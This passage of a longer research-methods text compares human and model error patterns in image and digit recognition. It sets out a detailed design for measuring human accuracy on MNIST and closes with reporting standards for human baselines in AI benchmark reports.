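The result also depends on whether the model is compared with one person or a majority. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues on questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 12.5 points more accurate than the average participant in guided search, who read the question first and viewed the image without a time limit. Of the 960 items, the model missed 28 that the majority of these participants got right, and the majority missed at most 71 that the model got right. The model's lead over the majority was therefore at most 43 items, or 4.5 points, with tied votes counted as correct.

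### Early experiments with distorted images

Researchers often distort images to get enough errors to compare. The first large comparisons used networks that are far out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to identify ten breeds of dog. They first studied 25 pictures of each breed, typically for about 11 minutes in total. After the researchers removed one person who scored 8%, the others averaged 92.9% on a set of clear photographs. The main test used 200 other photographs, half of them blurred and half covered with random noise, at five levels of distortion.

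People and three neural networks did about equally well on clear pictures, but people did much better on distorted ones. Training the networks on blurred or noisy pictures narrowed the gap without closing it.

The procedure may have favoured people somewhat. Each photograph appeared first at its strongest distortion and came back in a clearer version only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer also counted for all the clearer versions. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would have a 41% chance of being right within five attempts. The networks followed the same procedure, but under strong distortion the original networks assigned most photographs to one or two breeds, so their repeated attempts were less varied. Participants could also have noticed that a photograph came back only after a wrong answer.

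Dodge and Karam found little correlation between human and network errors. However, they compared how often people and networks mistook each breed for each other breed, not which photographs they got wrong. A person and a network could each mistake ten collies for Eskimo dogs without missing any of the same photographs.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 answers in twelve laboratory experiments, most with five or six participants. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. Three networks classified the same pictures.

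People and networks were about equally accurate when the researchers removed or changed the colours. People did better with all the other distortions, slightly so when contrast was low and by a larger margin when pictures were noisy, blurred or rotated. They also made different kinds of errors as the pictures got worse. People still spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories, while one network called almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

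People's lead over the networks depended on how the networks were trained. At one level of uniform noise, which randomly changes each pixel's brightness, people recognised about 46% of pictures. A network trained on this noise recognised over 70%, but networks trained only on other distortions scored 11% to 14%, where guessing would score about 6%. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, hardly helped with uniform noise, although the two look similar to people.

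*Beyond accuracy* then compared errors picture by picture, using ten people's answers from an earlier experiment. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, made errors very similar to ResNet-50's, with a kappa of 0.71, but its kappa with people was also only 0.07.

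*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out that part of this gap comes from differences in accuracy. Klein and colleagues also calculated intervals for a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with people. They confirmed that people were more consistent with each other than with the networks, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The experiment was therefore too small to rank networks of similar quality.

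### Results for newer models

Newer models share more errors with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with new kinds of distortion, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, but still describes the differences in behaviour as large.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) tested 45 models on 80 object silhouettes for which ten people's answers were already available. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of the 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the average kappa between two people (0.489). The other 30 fell below that average, and the typical one reached 78% of it, or about 0.38. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how human its errors were.

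These figures are rough because they come from 80 pictures. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so some pairs were less consistent with each other than the typical accurate model was with people.

The models' high accuracy also limits how consistent with people they can be. In the earlier study, people averaged 75% on the full set of 160 silhouettes. A model that got 95% right could have a kappa of at most 0.27 with a person who got 75% right, even if it missed only pictures that the person also missed. Athreya and Malladi argue that the gap between accuracy and consistency is not an artefact of the measure. Their argument is convincing for models of similar accuracy, because some of these had quite different kappas, but the most accurate models would have fallen below the human level of consistency no matter which pictures they missed.

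### From shared errors to shared mechanisms

Two respondents can share errors simply because some items are harder than others, so human-like errors don't by themselves show that a model works the way people do.

Suppose that 80 of 100 digits are clear and 20 are badly smudged. The sorter and the program read every clear digit correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance of reading a smudged one correctly. On average, each is right on 90% of the digits. They misread five of the smudged digits together and agree on 90 of the 100, on average, which gives the same kappa of 0.44 as before. Their methods may have nothing in common except that both work badly on smudged digits.

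Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. Two readers who recognised every MNIST digit would both be marked wrong on the ten images with clearly wrong labels, so their kappa would be 1.

*Beyond accuracy* describes similar errors as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. To show why they aren't sufficient, it gives the example of two sorting methods that always produce the same result by different steps. But similar errors are necessary only if the errors come from the strategy. Two people who read digits in exactly the same way, and whose only errors are random slips of the hand, would have a kappa near zero.

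An experiment with blurred pictures shows how the inference can go wrong. Researchers adapted Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, to classify them. On 17 experiments with altered images, it had a kappa of 0.31 with people, the highest reported at the time. One proposed explanation was that generating images had made it more human-like, which would have supported the theory that human vision also relies on an internal model of how images arise.

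Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They shrank or blurred the pictures for OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier, without retraining it:

| Respondent | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
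| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Shrinking the pictures was enough to give OpenCLIP a higher kappa than Imagen, so the theory about generating images isn't needed to explain Imagen's result. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the blurring works because it removes roughly the detail people can't see in 200 milliseconds. Shrinking the pictures also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human average, which raised the highest kappa it could reach. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Imagen has nearly the same accuracy and a lower kappa.

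### Images on which models disagree

It is hard to tell from ordinary test images which of several accurate models is most like people, because the models classify nearly all of the images the same way. Golan and colleagues therefore made images on which models disagree. Their program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one model confidently classified the image as, say, a 7 and another as a 3, so a person's answer could match at most one of them.

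The main experiment compared nine models trained on MNIST with the 30 people mentioned earlier, who rated which digits they saw in 720 of these artificial images and 100 ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's ratings and each model's. This measure needs no answer key, which is useful because many of the images have no correct answer.

Models trained only to tell digits apart often gave confident digit labels to images that looked meaningless to people. The Analysis by Synthesis model predicted human ratings best. It learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. But no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did. On the 100 ordinary digits, however, the models trained only to tell digits apart predicted human ratings better than Analysis by Synthesis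 did.

A second experiment compared 60 participants with seven models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. As in the first experiment, the best model overall combined classification with learning what the images look like, but it agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a similar process. Their evidence is stronger than Imagen's kappa because they ruled out some other explanations. For example, Analysis by Synthesis has a separate network for each digit, but giving an ordinary classifier ten separate networks did not make it more human-like. But Analysis by Synthesis did worse on ordinary digits, so it can't fully explain how people read them.

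### Which viewers a model resembles

Kang and colleagues asked whether a model's errors look more like those of people who glimpsed an image or those of people who could search it. For each of the 960 items, they took the majority answer in each of the four viewing conditions. They compared each model with each majority, counted the items where one was right and the other wrong, and divided that count by the number expected from random errors at the model's accuracy. This ratio is roughly 1 − κ.

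The study included six dual encoders and 14 autoregressive models. Dual encoders process the image separately from the text and pick the answer that fits the image best, like a person who has to take in the image before knowing what to look for. In the autoregressive models, a language model receives the image and the question together.

Five of the six dual encoders shared the most errors with people who glimpsed the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. The sixth was closest to people who had the same glimpse but knew the question in advance. Of the autoregressive models, eight were closest to people doing guided search and three to people who looked for as long as they liked before reading the question. The three least accurate were closest to people in one of the two glimpse conditions.

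None of the models agreed very closely with people. The highest kappas were about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the majority of the others in guided search.

Accuracy could explain the pattern, because every dual encoder was less accurate than every autoregressive model, and people who only glimpse an image also miss more items. To test this, Kang and colleagues shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among items that people found about equally difficult. This kept the model's accuracy and its tendency to fail on hard items, but removed any finer match with human errors.

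After shuffling, every model resembled the glimpse more than guided search. Difficulty and accuracy were therefore enough to produce this pattern, which five of the six dual encoders had shown before shuffling. Nine of the 14 autoregressive models, including the most accurate ones, were closer to guided search than difficulty and accuracy could explain.

The researchers also formed 16 pairs of one dual encoder and one autoregressive model, and removed items until both models in each pair had nearly the same accuracy. Guided search was still the closest condition for the autoregressive model in only six pairs, but it was not the closest for any dual encoder. Single models are hard to classify with confidence, because only five of the 20 kept the same closest condition at least 80% of the time when the researchers repeatedly resampled the items.

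How a model uses the image seems to affect which human condition it most resembles. An image encoder that compared pictures with the possible answers was closest to one of the glimpse conditions. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which feeds the same encoder's output and the question to a language model, was closest to guided search. But the two models also differ in training and size, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

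Kang and colleagues told 12 models to predict what a person would answer under a given viewing condition, such as after a glimpse. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but their answers came no closer to those of people who had seen the images that way. Researchers who want to know which items people miss after a glimpse therefore still have to test people.

Kang and colleagues decline to infer shared mechanisms from any of these similarities. The two types of model differ in training data, size and image processing, and the human conditions differ in more than viewing time.

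## A worked design: measuring human accuracy on MNIST

Nobody appears to have published a documented test of people on the full MNIST test set. Chaaban and Scheessele's students read about 670 envelope digits an hour, and at that pace one person could read all 10,000 MNIST test images in about 15 hours, or two working days. Human accuracy is hard to measure because people make so few errors that slips, wrong labels and differences between readers can each be as large as the error rate.

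### The claim and the readers

The researchers should first write down the claim they want to test. "People misread 0.2% of MNIST digits" doesn't specify which people, or whether a wrong keystroke counts as a misreading. A testable version would be "American adults who see one image at a time and can correct their keystrokes disagree with the answer key on a smaller share of the MNIST test images than this model does." They should also decide in advance which result would count against the claim.

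This version specifies American adults because Americans wrote the digits. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke that an American might take for a 7, and a reader used to that style might take an American 7 for a 1. *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* did not aim for a representative group, partly because most people are experts at recognising digits. That was reasonable in a study of how shrinking an image affects reading, but it is riskier here. Two people who both count as experts might miss 10 and 30 images, and a model that missed 20 would beat only one of them.

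Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as participants, because they may have fixed ideas about how to do the task. Another reason to recruit outsiders for MNIST is that many machine learning researchers have seen its best-known ambiguous images and may remember their labels.

### Showing the digits

*Deriving a Quantitative Relationship* displayed images about eight centimetres across, so each pixel of a full-resolution image was a square about three millimetres across. Enlarging an image this much adds no information and makes the edges of the squares more distracting. A smaller display might be easier to read, and a short pilot could check this. After that, every reader should see the images at the same physical size. The files store the digits as white on black, but the researchers could reverse this, as Chaaban and Scheessele did to imitate ink on an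 envelope.

The results of the shrinking experiment can't stand in for a new study. The paper summarises them with a fitted curve, in which x is the width of the image in pixels:

error rate ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(0.95x − 6.5))

At the full 28 pixels, this formula gives about two errors in a billion. The curve drops towards zero because the formula has no term for slips or illegible handwriting, which probably cause nearly all the errors at full resolution.

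The order of the images matters too. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the MNIST images back to their writers. High-school students wrote the first 5,001 test images, which are in random order. The other 4,999 come from only 48 census employees and follow the order of the original collection, which is grouped by writer. Someone who read the file from start to finish would see the harder handwriting first, and then about 100 consecutive digits from each employee, enough to get used to that person's handwriting. A model normally classifies each image separately, so human readers should see one image at a time, in random order.

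Each reader should also get the images in a different random order. In the envelope study, the students' average error rate was 2.0% in the first session, 2.5% in the second and 2.6% in the third, leaving out the four mislabelled images. The students may have been getting tired or bored, or the later images may have been harder, since all four students apparently saw the same images in each session. The researchers could have told these explanations apart if they had shuffled the images separately for each student.

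### Slips and corrections

A person who recognises every digit but presses the wrong key once in every 500 images makes 20 errors in 10,000, so key-press mistakes alone would produce the 0.2% human error rate usually quoted for MNIST.

Slips at about this rate are normal in careful work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* combined many studies and found errors in 0.29% of database fields when staff entered the data once, and in 0.14% when they entered it twice and compared the versions. A field often holds more than one character, so the rate per keystroke may be lower, but both figures are close to the error rate that an MNIST study would have to measure.

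The software should therefore display the typed digit next to the image and wait for the reader to confirm it. If the reader notices nine out of ten slips, only two of the 20 slips go uncorrected. The software should also save the first keystroke, so the researchers can report the error rate with and without corrections. Readers have to choose a digit for every image, as the model does, but they could press an extra key to mark an answer as unsure. Ying and colleagues had participants rate their confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer, but that would take too long with thousands of digits.

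To estimate how many slips remain, the researchers can show some images again a week later. Suppose a reader missed 20 images. The software mixes them with 480 that the reader got right, so that seeing an image again doesn't tell the reader they got it wrong. If the reader now gets 11 of the 20 right and makes the same mistake on the other nine, at most 11 of the original errors were slips. The number may be lower, because a reader who is torn between 4 and 9 might also change their answer. Only the first round should count towards the score, since the reader would otherwise get a second chance at the images they missed.

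Ordinary attention checks have far too few trials to measure a low lapse rate. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used ten calibration trials to measure how often each participant answered at random. If a participant lapses on average once in 500 trials, there is a 98% chance that ten trials contain no lapses.

Short checks can still identify people who are hardly paying attention. In an online experiment from *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), participants judged whether images were digits, and ten of the 500 images in each session were known MNIST digits. The researchers kept only the participants who got more than 70% of these ten right, which left 276 of 400. Someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 1% chance of failing this check, so bad luck can't explain why nearly a third of the participants failed. An MNIST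 study would be safer with supervised readers.

### Reviewing disputed labels

To check the answer key, new reviewers should look at every image that at least one reader missed, mixed with images that nobody missed. They should see only the image, and type the digit or mark it unreadable. The label changes only if a large majority, say four out of five, agree on a different digit. The researchers then report the score against both the original and the corrected key.

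Northcutt and colleagues showed reviewers a model's suggested label. This is an efficient way to search for errors, but it can sway an unsure reviewer. In a comparison between people and models, it also lets a model influence the answer key.

A few wrong labels can change the result. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, An, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined several networks and reached an accuracy of up to 99.91%, or nine errors on the 10,000 test images. But for ten of those images, Northcutt and colleagues' reviewers agreed on a digit different from the label. If the reviewers were right, the networks must have given the wrong digit for at least one of the ten, because giving the right digit for all of them would have counted as ten errors.

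Suppose a person makes 20 errors against the original key, 11 more than the networks, and the person's errors include all ten of these images. Correcting the key lowers the person's count to ten. The networks' count could be anywhere from one to 19, depending on how many of the wrong labels they had matched, so either side could lead on the corrected key.

For some images, the reviewers won't agree on any digit. Because Yadav and Bottou identified the writers, the researchers could look at other digits by the same person. If that writer always closes the loop of a 9, an open loop is probably a 4. The label would then record what the writer meant, which readers and models can't always tell from the one image they see.

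### How many readers and how many digits

Suppose one reader gets 20 of the 10,000 images wrong. The 95% interval for this reader's long-run error rate on similar digits runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%, which includes the 0.23% error rate of the 2012 network that Cireşan and colleagues called near-human. Even if the 0.2% human error rate had come from a careful test of one person on every image, it would not have been precise enough to show whether the person or the network was better. A paired test on the same images would be more sensitive, but it needs a list of the images the person missed.

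To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, a researcher needs about this many independent answers:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Measuring an error rate of 0.2% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 7,700 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 31,000.

This calculation treats readers as interchangeable. If their true error rates have a standard deviation of σ, and P readers give N answers in total, the margin is approximately

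m = 1.96 × √(σ²/P + p(1 − p)/N)

The following table shows how many answers are needed for the same 0.1-point margin if σ is also 0.1 points and each reader sees different images.

| Readers | Answers in total | Images per reader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no number is enough | – |
| 5 | 33,100 | 6,620 |
| 10 | 12,500 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 9,500 | 475 |

The value of σ is a guess. Among the four students who read envelope digits, the standard deviation of the error rate was about a fifth of the mean. The same ratio would make σ only 0.04 points here, but four students are too few for a reliable estimate.

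A sensible plan would have 20 people read 2,000 images each in three one-hour sessions, so that four people read every image. That takes 60 hours, or $1,200 at $20 an hour. This is more reading than the table requires, but four readers per image let the researchers distinguish images that most people miss from those that only one person misses. The margin would be between 0.06 and 0.10 points, depending on how often readers miss the same images.

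Readers might work faster than this, because typing is usually quicker than answering with a mouse, as the students in the envelope study did.

### The 50,000 recovered test digits

The makers of MNIST left 50,000 images out of the standard test set, and these were later lost. Yadav and Bottou recreated them by working out how the makers had processed the original scans. They also recreated the training images this way. After they realigned the 0.25% of images that were one pixel out of place, no pixel's brightness differed from the original by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference that a human reader would not notice.

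The recovered digits matter because researchers have used the official test set for decades. Keysers pointed out in 2007 that MNIST has no separate set of images for adjusting a program. Researchers may therefore try out many versions on the test images and publish the best result, which makes the error rate look too low. Yadav and Bottou tested several models, trained on the usual MNIST images, on both sets:

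| Model | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour method | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a more recent network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| TFKR-a, the best model in the comparison | 0.24% | 0.32% |

"Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits" concludes that repeated use of the test set has affected the published error rates, though less than many people feared, and that the ranking of the models has hardly changed. Another possible explanation for the worse results on the recovered digits is that the official 10,000 images happen to be slightly easier. That would affect every model, since all of them were tested on the same two sets of images.

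Testing people on both sets could help decide between these explanations, because nobody has adjusted human readers to the official test images. If people also made more errors on the recovered digits, those digits would probably be harder. If people did equally well on both sets, it would be more likely that researchers had fitted the models to the official images. The evidence might still be weak, though, because an increase from 0.2% to 0.27% is only seven more errors per 10,000 images.

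Fresh digits would also make the comparison between people and models more precise. At an error rate of 0.2%, people would miss 100 of the 50,000 images, whereas TFKR-a missed about 160. On the official test set, people would miss 20 images at that rate, and TFKR-a missed 24. If 25 people read 2,000 recovered digits each, with σ again at 0.1 points, the interval around 0.2% would run from about 0.14% to 0.26%, which excludes TFKR-a's 0.32%. The reading would take 75 hours in total.

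But using the recovered digits has drawbacks. Most published model results apply only to the official test set, so researchers would have to run the models again. This is possible for An and colleagues' networks, because their code is public. Northcutt and colleagues' audit also didn't cover the recovered digits. If 0.1% of the labels are clearly wrong, as on the official set, researchers would have about 50 mistakes to find. The writers aren't all new either, since the 250 students who wrote half of the official test set also wrote nearly half of the recovered digits.

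A first study should use the official images, because the existing claims about human performance on MNIST refer to them. The recovered digits would be better for a new claim about a current model.

### How the design compares with a published framework

The framework by Cowley and colleagues has three principles. Researchers should consider how human and machine abilities differ, give people and machines matching items, and follow good practice in psychology, which includes pilots, random order, attention checks and a measure of how much participants vary. The MNIST design follows most of this advice.

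Cowley and colleagues tested the framework on learning to recognise new objects. Participants studied five kinds of computer-generated object, with five examples of each, and then saw a single example of a sixth kind. The objects were unfamiliar so that people could not draw on past experience, and blurred reminder images stayed on the screen so that the task would not test memory. The researchers analysed results from 134 online participants, who were paid about $15 an hour.

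| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items, five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy items, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard items, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard items, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The model scored higher than people on hard items when it had seen five examples, but far lower whenever it had seen only one example. A single overall score would not have shown this pattern. An MNIST report could likewise give separate error rates for digits written by students and by census employees.

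Some of the framework's advice suits MNIST less well. Cowley and colleagues suggest that researchers might leave out items that are too difficult or frustrating, because participants may stop trying. On MNIST, this would remove the illegible digits, which may account for much of the human error rate. They also used 200 trials to represent a much larger set, which was enough to show gaps of more than 30 percentage points. But a person with an error rate of 0.2% has a 67% chance of making no errors on 200 digits.

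Their intervals may also be too narrow. The human score of 94.6% has a 95% interval from 94.3% to 94.8%. With 134 people, an interval that narrow would require individual scores to have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, which seems very small for online participants. The calculation probably treated all the answers as independent, although each person gave many of them.

### What the report should state

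Where Cowley and colleagues mainly cover the design of a study, *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers how to report one. It has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, and its section on human baselines applies to digits with few changes:

| STREAM item | What an MNIST report would state |
|---|---|
| Participants and qualifications | number of readers, their ages and eyesight, and where they learned to write |
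| Recruitment | how the researchers found them, and any bias this may cause, such as recruiting only students |
| Test conditions | image size, time limit, rules for corrections, pay, and time spent per digit |
| Statistics | mean error rate with a 95% interval, and why the researchers chose these measures |
| Differences from the model's test | for example, that each person read 2,000 images and the model classified all 10,000 |
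| Reason if there is no baseline | why the researchers did not test people, and what readers can compare the model's score with instead |

Qualifications need the most adaptation. STREAM's example describes experts with doctorates in biology, but good eyesight and familiarity with American handwriting matter more for reading digits. Several items from other parts of the standard also carry over, including the number of test items, the scoring method, the quality checks on the answer key and the exact version of the model. The items on threat models, safety measures and withholding dangerous details do not apply.

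STREAM also requires all of this information to be in the report itself, even if another paper has already published the baseline. Under this rule, anyone who quoted the 0.2% figure for MNIST would have had to state how many people took the test, and would have noticed that the 1995 paper doesn't include that number.

A more doubtful reason that STREAM accepts for leaving out a baseline is that the task is trivially easy for people, so a human score would not be informative. Many researchers would probably have said this about MNIST. To meet the criterion in full, they must support the explanation with details, such as their sources. For a digit benchmark, that support should include a measured error rate.

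The standard assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed study can meet every criterion if its report describes the flaws openly.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to assess three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report met 16 in part or in full for at least one test, and no report met the other seven. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

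The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts.

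Reed and colleagues note that one of the added scores came from a different question format than the model's. On a set of virology questions, the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. In the o3 report, which also used the easier format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the benchmark's makers tested the two models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Comparing Gemini's score with the experts' therefore probably overstates Gemini's advantage.

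The assessment is limited because Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and only one of them made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. They reduced the risk of mistakes by discussing every rating together and sending the results to the companies for comment. They chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report from that period was probably less complete. They thought reporting had become more detailed over time, so newer reports may do better.
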